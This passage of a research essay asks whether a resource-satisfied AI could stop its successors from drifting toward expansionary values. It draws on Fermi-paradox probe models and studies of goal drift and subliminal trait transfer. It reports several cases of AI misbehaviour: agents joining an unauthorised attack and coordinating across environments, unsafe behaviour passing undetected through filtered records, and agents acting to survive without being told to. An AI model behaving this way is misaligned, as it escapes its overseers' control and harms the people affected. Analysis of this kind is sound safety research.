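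Because the agent and its successor use the same system, the agent could prove that the successor's proofs are always right only by proving the same of its own. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Roughly, a consistent system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent can therefore approve particular decisions that it has checked, but it can't give the successor general permission to act on whatever the successor proves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

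The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system of proof, and that successor can trust one with a weaker system still. An agent that starts a hundred levels up could build a chain of a hundred successors. But each successor could prove less than its maker, which is the opposite of what the agent wanted.

A satisfied AI may not need proof, since it settles for a high enough chance of success. But to keep the total risk to about 1% over a million successors, it would need each new design to have only about a one in 100 million chance of acquiring expansionary values. The AI couldn't confirm such a low rate by testing a few thousand designs, because it would probably see no failures even if the true rate were a thousand times higher.

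The AI could instead avoid most of the handovers by reusing one design it understands. But it might eventually face a problem that the design isn't clever enough to solve, and have to choose between losing its position and trusting a successor it can't fully check.

### Pressure from competitors

An AI that isn't alone may not be able to progress slowly and carefully. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for this danger, as Buhler notes in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*. When safety measures reduce performance, intense competition encourages people to cut corners on safety. Dafoe argues that competition can also erode any human value that puts its holders at a disadvantage.

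Safeguards against value change can put an AI at a competitive disadvantage. Storing five copies of its values takes almost no resources, so competition gives it little reason to stop. But if each copy of the AI spends one hour in ten on tests, the group loses a tenth of its working time, and a rival that skips the tests could outgrow it. Shulman warns that emulations in a fiercely competitive economy might have to adopt changes that raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or altered values.

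Shulman also gives a reason to think that competition would favour some kinds of stability. Members of a superorganism wouldn't make unauthorised copies of themselves or undercut one another, so the group could earn more from its inventions and reinvest the profits. Hanson replied that ordinary property rights and contracts could achieve most of these gains more cheaply. Even if Shulman is right, competition would preserve only the values of the groups that won, and those groups might well be expansionary.

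Rivals could agree to stop competing if each could check that the other was keeping its promise. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code everyone could read, and would send only short public messages, so that they couldn't smuggle out secrets. Regularly returning them to a saved state would erase whatever else they had learned, so each side could admit them without fearing that they would use it to plan an attack. Two satisfied AIs should find such an agreement easy to accept, since neither wants the other's resources, but an AI that wants everything might keep to it only until it expected to win.

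Hanson doubts more broadly whether design can escape selection for long, a phrase from 2022 that Buhler uses when discussing early value lock-in. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson observed that in both evolution and human organisations, values agree much more on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. If several designers compete, those that gain the most resources will build the most successors, so selection can also act on their designs.

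This pattern is good evidence about groups that can't copy their members or bring back their founders, but weaker evidence about an AI that can do both. MacAskill makes a similar point about history in general by comparing it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but eventually settles in one slot.

A satisfied AI would find it easier to stay in control if it didn't expand into space. Shulman, like Sandberg, thought that a civilisation had to establish coordination before it dispersed into space. A signal can cross the Earth in a small fraction of a second, so an AI that keeps all its copies on Earth can compare them almost continuously.

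## The view that restraint outlasts expansion

Even an AI that kept its successors' values fixed for a million years could fail to do so in the next million. Some writers give reasons to think such a failure would do little lasting damage, because anything that keeps expanding eventually destroys itself, wears out or provokes its neighbours. On this view, selection favours satisfied AIs, and the AI with the power station will long outlast its expansionary offshoots.

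### Growth that ends in collapse

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that civilisations devoted to territory and violence don't survive long once they have apocalyptic weapons. Those that survive have learned to live with others in mutual respect, and this must be true of every state and individual "with very high precision". Sagan and Newman concluded that the only societies that last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy are those least likely to conquer it. Hanson quotes this passage in his 1998 paper, along with a similar argument by the astronomer Michael Papagiannis (1984). Papagiannis thought that the distances between stars confine each civilisation to finite resources, and that only those that replace material growth with other goals survive the resulting crisis.

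Sagan and Newman's argument depends on a link between expansion and aggression, and that link is weaker for an AI. An AI that controls its planet has nobody there to fight, whether it wants one power station or every star in the galaxy, so apocalyptic weapons would not weed out the AIs that want to expand.

*Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017), on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, quotes another of their arguments, which fits machines better. In a society of immortals, space travel is more dangerous than staying at home, so selection gradually removes anyone without a deep desire to live as long as possible. The result is a civilisation with "a profound commitment to stasis". But this assumes that the adventurous don't multiply faster than the cautious to begin with, and self-copying probes could do so even if most were lost in flight.

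Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue from resources instead of weapons. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens if they have had plenty of time to spread through the galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum answer that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent civilisation. On Earth, populations that grew exponentially have often used up what they depended on, while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have not grown this way. Civilisations elsewhere may have grown too slowly to reach us, or collapsed. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) takes this to mean that any lasting civilisation will tend to keep its economy steady or let it shrink, as the AI with its one power station would.

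Interstellar expansion can't solve the problem of population growth even with perfect technology, as von Hoerner argued in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975). If settlers fill a sphere whose edge moves outwards at the speed of light, its volume grows by 3% a year when its radius is 100 light-years, but by only 1% a year at 300 light-years and 0.1% at 3,000. A population that grows by 1% a year must therefore grow more slowly or run out of room within a few centuries.

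This rules out endless exponential growth, but the edge of the sphere can keep moving at the same speed while growth inside it slows. Haqq-Misra and Baum give the usual estimate for spreading through the galaxy as 1 to 100 million years. Settlers would have to advance less than about 10 light-years every million years to take longer than the 10 billion years the galaxy's disc has existed. A shortage of resources at home doesn't explain why every civilisation would move so slowly.

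### The case for a compact civilisation

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks advanced civilisations would have little reason to settle the galaxy even if they could. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps taking over more stars, with a "city-state", which stays compact and tries to make the best use of what it has. A city-state avoids the delays and noise of communicating over long distances, and it could last for a very long time on local energy. Fusion in a star converts less than 1% of the star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times that much energy.

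Ćirković's main argument is that minds running on computers would lose most of the motive for building empires. Humans spread over the Earth partly because natural selection gave them drives to reproduce, protect their children and fill every available niche. Minds on computers would have no genes to pass on, so he expects these drives to fade. A city-state would still be curious about the galaxy, but it could watch from home or send out tiny probes. He adds that city-states have been far more common in human history than empires, though he considers this his weakest argument.

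These arguments fit a satisfied AI, but they do little to explain why other AIs would be satisfied too. An AI can want more stars without any biological drive if its goal never levels off. Greater efficiency doesn't change that, since two efficiently used stars still produce twice as much as one. Ćirković himself later made a similar point in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that an AI that maximised spaceships would quickly defeat one that maximised paperclips, and would be far more likely to leave descendants and fill the universe with its values.

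### Probes that wear out or eat one another

Expansion might also fail for mechanical reasons. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggests that self-copying probes would suffer an error catastrophe, in which each generation's tools make slightly worse tools for the next until copying becomes impossible. This can happen even if the probe's software and blueprints stay perfect. Living cells face the same danger, because the structures that build their proteins are partly made of proteins. In most cells, these structures are accurate enough that the errors settle at a stable level.

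In Kowald's model, the condition of a probe after n generations is S(n) = q^n, where q is the fraction of its function that each generation keeps. The time needed to build the next generation is

T(n) = a/(S(n) − d),

where a sets the overall pace and d is the condition at which copying stops. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its function, so q is 0.95, and that copying stops at d = 0.1. The first generation takes 500 years to build, and the probes travel at 1% of the speed of light between stars 5 light-years apart. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but need another 114,000 for the next 100. After 45 generations they can no longer copy themselves, so they never get beyond 225 light-years.

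The probes die out in this model only because Kowald assumes that they steadily deteriorate. If each generation lost 0.01% of its function instead of 5%, the line would last for about 23,000 generations and could travel 115,000 light-years, enough to cross the galaxy. Forty-five flights of 2,300 light-years each would also be enough. The model also gives every probe in a generation the same quality. If quality varied, the formula for T(n) implies that better-made probes would copy themselves sooner, so the lines with the most accurate tools would spread faster than the others.

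Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the error catastrophe, but argues that they would have no reason to. Greater accuracy makes copying slower, and engineers who live for at most a few thousand years would rather have quick results from nearby stars. An AI that doesn't age has no such reason to hurry. It also has to solve the same copying problem at home, because the machines that maintain its power station will wear out and need replacing. If it can keep the station running for a million years, it can probably build probes that last as long.

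Another suggestion is that copying errors would turn some probes into predators that take other probes apart for materials. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) tested whether this would clear the galaxy of probes. Forgan simulated 500 stars and modelled the probes at each one with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. In the model, ordinary probes multiply until they approach a local limit, predators multiply by consuming them, and both travel between neighbouring stars. Predators that find no prey die out.

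In Forgan's basic setup, each star could support 20,000 ordinary probes without predators. With predators, the equations for a single star settle at about 1,000 ordinary probes, a 95% reduction, and 430 predators. Forgan also varied the growth rates, the local limits and the traffic between stars. The numbers sometimes rose and fell over millions of years, but large populations of probes persisted, and Forgan concluded that predators can't explain why we don't see any probes.

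Predators also wouldn't necessarily catch up with the probes at the edge. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that predators start later and, like the probes, have to stop to copy themselves, so the region they occupy is always smaller than the region the probes have reached.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think Forgan's predators are too dependent on their prey, because a probe that eats other probes can presumably still mine asteroids. When they add this ability to the equations, the predators drive the original probes to extinction and then multiply about as fast as the originals would have. If the prey were copies of a satisfied AI, the restrained copies would disappear and the acquisitive ones would take their place.

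The numbers stop growing exponentially only if the predators can't live without their prey. Chen and colleagues warn designers who want their probes to spread that this might happen by accident if, as a safety measure, a probe stops gathering resources when it no longer recognises its own kind. A single fault might then affect both recognition and gathering, producing a predator that eats only the original probes. An AI that wanted its probes to stay few might consider that an advantage, but it would be relying on that fault to limit the damage from all the others.

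### Attacks on expanders

Neighbours could also stop an expander by force. If some civilisations destroy or confine any other that grows conspicuously, only quiet ones will last. Ćirković mentions a version of this idea by Parkinson (2004), in which efficient city-states contain would-be empire-builders. He adds that settlers who meet active resistance would need far more resources than settlers who find empty stars.

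But the attackers have to notice the expansion and arrive in time. Suppose a city-state 100 light-years away sees an expander's first launch and sends weapons at half the speed of light. The light takes 100 years to reach the city-state and the weapons take 200 years to arrive, so the expander has 300 years. If its settlers advance at a tenth of the speed of light, they could be 30 light-years from home by then, in a region with more than 300 stars. The attackers would need to reach every settlement there, which would make them fairly expansionary themselves. Being inconspicuous also helps more in this kind of conflict than being satisfied. An expander with faint engines and no large structures might escape attack more easily than a satisfied AI with a bright power station.

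Settlers might instead destroy one another. Torres, who studies existential risk, argued in a 2018 article in Nautilus that colonising space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Settlers on different planets would gradually become different species, with cultures and minds too different for them to trust each other. Each would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would mistake this for preparation for an attack. Torres's work on this drew on *Dark Skies*, a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney.

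On Earth, a government can end this kind of spiral by enforcing the law, but Torres, like Sandberg, doubts that anyone could enforce rules over such distances. Deterrence would also be unreliable, because with billions of species in space, the victim of an attack might not know whom to retaliate against. Even a peaceful species might then strike first out of fear.

In his reply, Ćirković said that Torres had given biological motives to beings that were no longer biological. He argued that aggression and territoriality came from natural selection, and that anyone who expects them to persist without it has to explain why. He also doubted Torres's suggestion that future weapons could destroy civilisations on a vast scale. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way, for example, would require converting more than 3,000 stars like the sun entirely into energy, and would take at least ten million years.

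The figures about weapons are persuasive, but Torres's security dilemma needs only fear and uncertainty, which machines could have without inheriting any aggression. Even so, a dangerous galaxy would not clearly favour restraint. If nobody could police such distances, as Torres argues, it is also harder to believe that city-states could contain every empire-builder. And in a galaxy where fear leads to first strikes, an AI with one planet is an easy target, while settlers around a thousand stars would probably survive the loss of a few. Torres gives an AI with enough foresight a good reason not to send out settlers, but that doesn't mean selection would remove settlers once they had left.

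### Collapse that comes too late

Expansion dies out only if enough colonies collapse before founding others. Suppose each colony has a 40% chance of collapsing before it founds any, and otherwise founds two and then collapses. Although every colony eventually collapses, the average colony founds 1.2 others, and a line that begins with one colony has a one in three chance of continuing for as long as it can find new stars. The line is certain to die out only if at least half the colonies collapse before founding others. If each successful colony founds ten others, that threshold rises to nine in ten.

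Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that a civilisation might colonise the whole galaxy before it collapsed, leaving what they call a "graveyard civilization". But to end the expansion everywhere, a collapse would need a cause that affected every colony, such as a shared design fault. Natural disasters would not be enough. Forgan notes that radiation from the black hole at the centre of the galaxy could affect civilisations within about 10,000 light-years, which is only part of the galaxy.

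Sebastian (2026) argues in *Against Grabby Expansion* that expanders exhaust themselves before they can spread, because the energy needed to control space rises faster than the amount of space controlled. The paper is self-published, and Sebastian developed it in dialogue with the AI model Claude. In its simulation, persistence was 4.5 times higher in populations that kept themselves stable than in populations that expanded. Those that started out expansionary became extinct even when they could split into smaller groups. However, Sebastian built the high energy demands of expansion into the simulation and says it isn't independent evidence for them. He also leaves open whether expanders could survive by sharing those demands when they split.

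The view also has to be true of almost every lineage. Sagan and Newman suggested that civilisations would choose not to build self-copying probes because copying errors would be dangerous. Forgan objects that civilisations are rarely united, and that a few individuals with advanced technology could break any ban. This objection is weaker against a single AI that controls its planet, but the same restraint would have to hold on every other planet. Brown (2000) pointed out in a mailing-list post that a tiny minority of replicators would eventually dominate any population where selection can operate, so we can't rely on selection to preserve restraint.

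### Regions that expansion leaves empty

In Hanson's model, a wave of racing settlers can leave a quiet neighbourhood behind it, so a quiet neighbourhood does not by itself show that restraint wins. This is partly because new seeds are less likely to find a free site as the good ones fill up. Since some seeds also fail in flight, launching more eventually stops being worthwhile, which limits the share of stars that anyone settles.

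A region like this would look as quiet as one that a satisfied AI has left alone, but only the settlers would have removed the resources that support the fastest growth. They leave most of the stars because stopping would slow them down, and their civilisation is still growing somewhere else. The satisfied AI has no use for the nearby stars, and its civilisation stays small.

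## What existing systems show about values passing from one to the next

Experiments on existing AI systems give some evidence on each of the three conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and differential growth. Researchers can watch how an agent treats its goal over a long task, train one model on another's output, and let a population of agents compete. This evidence is indirect, because no existing AI has controlled a planet or had ten thousand years to change.

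### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

Language models sometimes stop pursuing a goal even though nobody has told them to. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave four models a simulated investment fund to manage. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent it emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, but never told it to switch. They measured drift as how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80% without pressure to 60% with it would give a drift score of 0.2.

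All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. More capable models didn't always drift less. With the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Most of the drift disappeared when the instructions called the goal the model's only one and told it to ignore the other. The models drifted in both directions, but further away from profit than towards it, so these results give no reason to expect drift to favour acquisition.

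Another of the experiments comes closer to testing a satisfied AI. The fund's overall goal was to cut emissions, but the model first had to make profits until the fund reached a set size. Profit was therefore a satiable goal, which the model had to stop pursuing once the fund was large enough. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought, even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell what it already held.

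The models generally drifted more by keeping old investments than by making new ones that conflicted with their goal. If a satisfied AI had the same fault, it might keep spare parts it no longer needed, which would matter much less than collecting more.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Putting a long stretch of meaningless text between the instructions and the decision produced little drift. Filling the record with examples of the model giving nonsensical replies produced more. The researchers consider this only suggestive evidence that models tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour is already in their history.

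### Drift inherited from another agent's record

If agents copy patterns from their own history, they may also copy them from another agent's. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had these models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and gave them the full record of its actions.

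Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but did not return to it completely. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the task included a change of goal after 32 quarters. Most of the others bought the right stocks with new money but kept the old ones.

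A model's own record could have a similar effect. Some models pursued profit for 15 quarters and were then instructed to reduce emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. But the results depend on the setting. When Menon and colleagues had models rank patients in a simulated emergency room, nearly all the models recovered from a predecessor's drift under pressure. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may be more reliable.

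These experiments suggest a weakness in Shulman's plan to keep replacing workers with fresh copies. A fresh copy starts with the original values, but it may still imitate its predecessor's mistakes if it must read the predecessor's log to continue the work. The AI could avoid this by passing on only the facts needed for the job, though it would have to decide which facts those are.

This kind of drift is also much weaker than a lasting change of values, because the goals came from the models' instructions and the experiments did not alter the models themselves. Without the emails or the misleading record, the same model would start again with its original tendencies. Arike and colleagues say they did not investigate goals that models acquire in training, which are closer to what a satisfied AI would need to preserve.

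According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack. This shows that one company's agents can act differently from one another on a large scale, but not that those that joined had different values from the rest, because their tasks or the messages they had read could explain the difference. The agents also didn't decide independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents in separate environments coordinating their work for days.

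### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor that trains on its predecessor's output can acquire more than the output appears to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on it. In their experiment, Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model that prefers a particular animal continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed anything that wasn't in the right format, and a "student" model trained on the numbers that remained. The student then tended to name the teacher's favourite animal, although no animal appeared in its training data. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and written reasoning.

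The researchers offered a mathematical explanation for cases where the student and teacher start with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student further from the teacher as measured by the teacher's training objective. In their experiments, transfer occurred only when the two models shared a starting point or behaved very similarly.

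Harmful traits can pass on in this way too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers want, could transfer even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. Inherited traits can also be stronger with more data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured strength of the trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000.

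Inspecting each example might not reveal that unsafe behaviour is being passed on. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes unsafe behaviour passing between agents through records that researchers had filtered. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the unsafe teacher's records, leaving none for some tasks. The researchers could not identify what carried the behaviour. It may have been the pattern of missing tasks, in which case someone could approve every remaining record and still miss it.

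Error-correcting storage would therefore protect a satisfied AI's copies, but not necessarily successors that it trained on its own output. Suppose the AI had a faint drive to acquire more, too weak to affect its decisions while it was securing the power station. Its successors might learn that drive from its output even if it wrote only about maintenance. Subliminal learning could also pass on the AI's satisfaction, since it doesn't favour unwanted traits over wanted ones.

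### When the transfer fails

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when this addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they retrained all the weights.

The transfer also depended on the student having the same standing instructions in testing as in training. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with those instructions, but in only 13% without them. A successor might therefore show an inherited trait in some situations but not others.

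Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer even when they retrained all of a model's weights, so it doesn't require LoRA. They also found it between teachers and students with different starting points. For each pairing, they trained comparison students on numbers from a model without the teacher's animal preference, then counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than every comparison student. The table gives results for small models, with the typical increase in probability, in percentage points, among the students counted.

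| Relation between teacher and student | Students that passed | Typical increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models did occur, but it was usually weak. The strongest cases among these small models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. A more direct method, in which the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word in text the student had written, worked better. With it, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In another comparison using this method, students did not consistently inherit more from a copy of the same model than from a different one.

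A satisfied AI couldn't rely on a new design to block every inherited trait, especially if it used its own judgements to train the successor. It also couldn't assume that the new design would inherit the traits it wanted to keep. Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pass on a preference is separate from its ability to acquire one, so reversing the roles of two models could greatly change the result.

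### Traits that fade over generations

A trait that passes from one model to the next won't necessarily persist over many generations. Vo and colleagues tested this in three separate lines of models. They trained each line's teacher to prefer owls, then trained ten successive generations, each on numbers from the one before. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, but the share fell to 56% after one generation and 21% after ten. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers.

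Two of the three lines began with teachers chosen because a lot of their output passed the filter, so these results may overstate how well traits usually survive. As well as mentions of owls, the researchers measured how far each student's internal activity had moved in the direction that separated the owl-loving teachers from the original model. After ten generations, this measure was still more than half of its value in the teachers. Without the usual standing instructions, the last students never mentioned owls, so someone who checked only their answers could have concluded that the trait was gone. Yet the internal measure was still positive for every question.

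Mentions fell by an average of about 10% per generation from the first generation to the tenth. Similar fading could limit the growth of an expansionary line. Suppose a line starts with one member and produces enough successors to double in the first generation, but its tendency to multiply then weakens by 10% each generation. The line grows by 100%, then 90%, then 81%, and so on, until it levels off at about 3,500 members. If it kept doubling, it would pass a million after 20 generations.

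This assumes that the tendency fades equally in every branch. If it faded less in some branches, those would multiply faster, and selection could preserve a tendency that training alone would have lost. A variant could also prevent any fading by copying its weights exactly.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that traits mostly faded or held steady when each model trained on its predecessor's output. But traits could reliably grow stronger when researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own answers. Starting each cycle with a fresh model prevented this, which supports Shulman's proposal to keep going back to a saved version.

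Vo and colleagues also started every generation from the same original model, so as the preference for owls faded, the students became more like that model. If the original were satisfied, fading would tend to remove expansionary traits that appeared later. If the original were more acquisitive and satisfaction were added later, each restart could remove some of that satisfaction.

### Copies, parasites and selection

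*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a model that reproduces by copying its weights exactly can multiply but can't evolve. Selection also tends to reduce copying errors, because most changes that have any effect are harmful, and a language model could reduce its error rate to zero, which no organism can do. This supports the view that an AI could keep its copies satisfied. But an expansionary variant could also use exact copying to keep its descendants expansionary.

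Hintze also tested small language models that reproduced imperfectly. In three successive generations of one line, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest all had changes that prevented them from reproducing. When Hintze added material that didn't affect reproduction, one model acquired a harmless change there and passed it to all 20 of its offspring. Selection could also improve such models and adapt them to narrow tasks.

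These results are hard to apply to powerful AIs. The models had at most about 1.2 million parameters, compared with billions in ordinary language models. Hintze thinks a large model can't yet reproduce by teaching its offspring, for technical and economic reasons. A large model could copy its weights instead, but its size would make secret copies easy to detect with current hardware and methods.

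Ray (1991) wrote self-copying programs by hand and had them compete for memory and processing time in a system called Tierra. Shorter programs soon appeared that lacked some of the copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Ray had not designed these "parasites", as he called them, but he had deliberately made them possible by having the system flip random bits during copying, as the course page *TIERRA* explains. Tierra is good evidence that selection can produce programs that exploit others once copies differ, but it provides little evidence about how often copies would differ if their designer were trying to keep them identical.

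Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, come closest to showing selection across generations of modern AI agents. They put 20 agents in a market where each earned money by answering arithmetic questions. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a rewritten version of a profitable agent's. Agents had no memory, and nobody told them how the market worked.

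In one market, agents lost money for wrong answers, and their average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, agents paid for every word or part of a word they produced, but not for mistakes. Their output roughly halved, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In eight of ten runs of this second market, all the agents at the end descended from a single original agent. The rewriting may have had some effect apart from selection, because accuracy also rose in a group without selection, though not by a statistically significant amount.

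The fall in accuracy shows how selection for one trait can change another. Long answers in this experiment tended to be more accurate, so a market that favoured short answers also favoured less accurate ones. A satisfied AI could have the same problem if it made more copies of whichever workers kept its power station running most reliably. If the most reliable workers also held the largest stocks of spare parts, later workers would want larger stocks, even though the AI had never rewarded them for that.

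Selection can also favour agents that keep more for themselves. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) calculated which language models would spread if their numbers depended on their success in a game where players had to contribute towards a shared target. In the smallest groups, the model that contributed least became the most common, although the groups then reached their targets less often than if the models had been chosen at random. In larger populations, a different model won when the risk of failure was moderate or high. The calculation covered existing models and did not test whether successors become more selfish.

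Existing models may already show some of the behaviour that selection could act on. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), every model acted to survive in a simulated world without being told to. Some put themselves first, while others gave up resources for their group or tried to reproduce even when doing so harmed them. The paper attributes this to human writing in the training data. An agent that seeks enough energy to survive doesn't necessarily want more without limit, but differences like these could matter if acquisitive agents produced more successors.

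No study has yet shown selection for resource-seeking across generations of AI agents. To test for it, researchers could start with agents that stop gathering resources once they have enough, allow small changes in their successors' goals, and let agents that gather more produce more successors. The agents would need to acquire their goals through training, because a goal that exists only in an agent's instructions disappears when someone deletes those instructions.

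## Whether one escaped variant could be stopped

A satisfied AI's descendants can spread even when their values rarely drift. One successor or copy with expansionary values is enough if it leaves home and keeps going, even if everything else the AI built stays satisfied.

### The odds of a single exception

If each successor has a one in a million chance of turning out expansionary and the AI builds a million of them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With ten million successors, it is more than 99.99%. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) similarly argues that each settled star system may be very unlikely to go rogue, but that across billions of slowly diverging galaxies it is "a statistical inevitability" that one will.

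A satisfied AI has some control over these odds because it decides how many successors to build. One power station doesn't need billions of them, and if a thousand are enough, the chance of a variant falls to 0.1%.

The 63% figure also depends on each successor's values being drawn independently. If all million successors share one design, and that design has a one in a million chance of being expansionary, the chance that any of them is expansionary is only one in a million.

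Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI's precautions work perfectly, and a 10% chance that they have a flaw that makes one successor in 100,000 expansionary. The average rate is still one in a million, yet the chance of at least one variant among a million successors is about 10%. To get 63%, we have to assume that we know the rate exactly and that failures are independent.

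### How fast a lone variant could grow

Suppose the AI has a trillion copies that never multiply, and a single variant begins to double. After 40 doublings, the variant's line has about 1.1 trillion members, more than all the original copies. If each doubling takes a thousand years, this takes 40,000 years, a very short time in the history of a galaxy. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) repeats an estimate that unrestrained probes could consume the galaxy within 150 generations, leaving about 10^47 of them. The expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

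Real growth would be slower, since new probes need somewhere to go. Suppose each star supports 20,000 probes, as in Forgan's basic simulation, and there are 0.004 stars per cubic light-year. A trillion probes then need 50 million stars, which would fill a sphere about 1,400 light-years in radius. Probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take 14,000 years to cover that distance, even if they could double every year. This limit can delay the variant by thousands of years, but the variant still overtakes a population that isn't growing.

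The variant is most vulnerable at the start, when a single breakdown could end its line. If only one variant in ten survived long enough to build working copies, the 63% chance of an expanding line would fall to about 10%. If the AI built ten times as many successors, the chance would return to 63%.

### Why a satisfied AI might let it go

The scenario so far includes no attempt to stop the variant. An AI that controls its planet could probably destroy one disobedient copy, but it may have no reason to. It doesn't want other stars, so it loses nothing when a variant settles them. The variant is a threat only if it or its descendants might come back and interfere with the power station.

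The satisficer from the earlier example has a 0.95 chance of keeping its station running and accepts anything above 0.9. If a departing variant has a probability q of returning and destroying the station, the AI's chance of success falls to 0.95(1 − q), which stays above 0.9 as long as q is below about 5%. The AI would therefore let five variants leave, one after another, if each had a 1% chance of returning and destroying the station. A sixth would lower its chance of success below 0.9, but by then the first five could have been multiplying for thousands of years.

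A maximiser would act against the first variant if doing so improved its chances even slightly, but it would also have reasons of its own to expand. A satisfied AI does not expand because it is willing to accept small risks, and for the same reason it would probably let others expand. It would need a further reason to intervene, such as a goal that penalises anything its descendants take as if it had taken it itself.

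The AI may also be less secure than other defenders. It can't rely on the scorched-earth threat that Sandberg expects to deter invaders, because carrying it out would destroy the one thing the AI wanted. And a variant that only wanted to remove a possible rival wouldn't mind if the station were destroyed.

### Defence that requires expansion

An AI that wants to guard one thing forever, like the red car in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, has a reason to build defences across space. They add on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that even a fully satisfiable AI may treat humans as a threat, because humans could build a rival superintelligence. A variant would be a more immediate threat, since it may already have the AI's technology and know where the station is.

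Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, imagine a dominant group that has no use for the universe but wants to stop others from escaping into it. Fugitives might leave too fast to catch, or scatter in so many directions that some get through. The group's best defence is to send "police probes" to most of the universe before any fugitives arrive.

Fear of aliens could also lead to expansion. Each civilisation might be happy to leave space empty, but none can be sure that the others will, and one side's defensive measures look like an attack to the other. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that claiming the universe first always minimises the risk, since it takes so few resources.

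That conclusion depends on the police probes being reliable. Each probe is another successor, and if one in a million turns out expansionary, sending a probe to each of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars would produce about 250,000 expansionary variants, already in place with equipment and raw materials. The AI's original million successors included only one such variant on average. To keep the chance of even one expansionary probe in the galaxy to 1%, the AI would need a failure rate of about one in 25 trillion.

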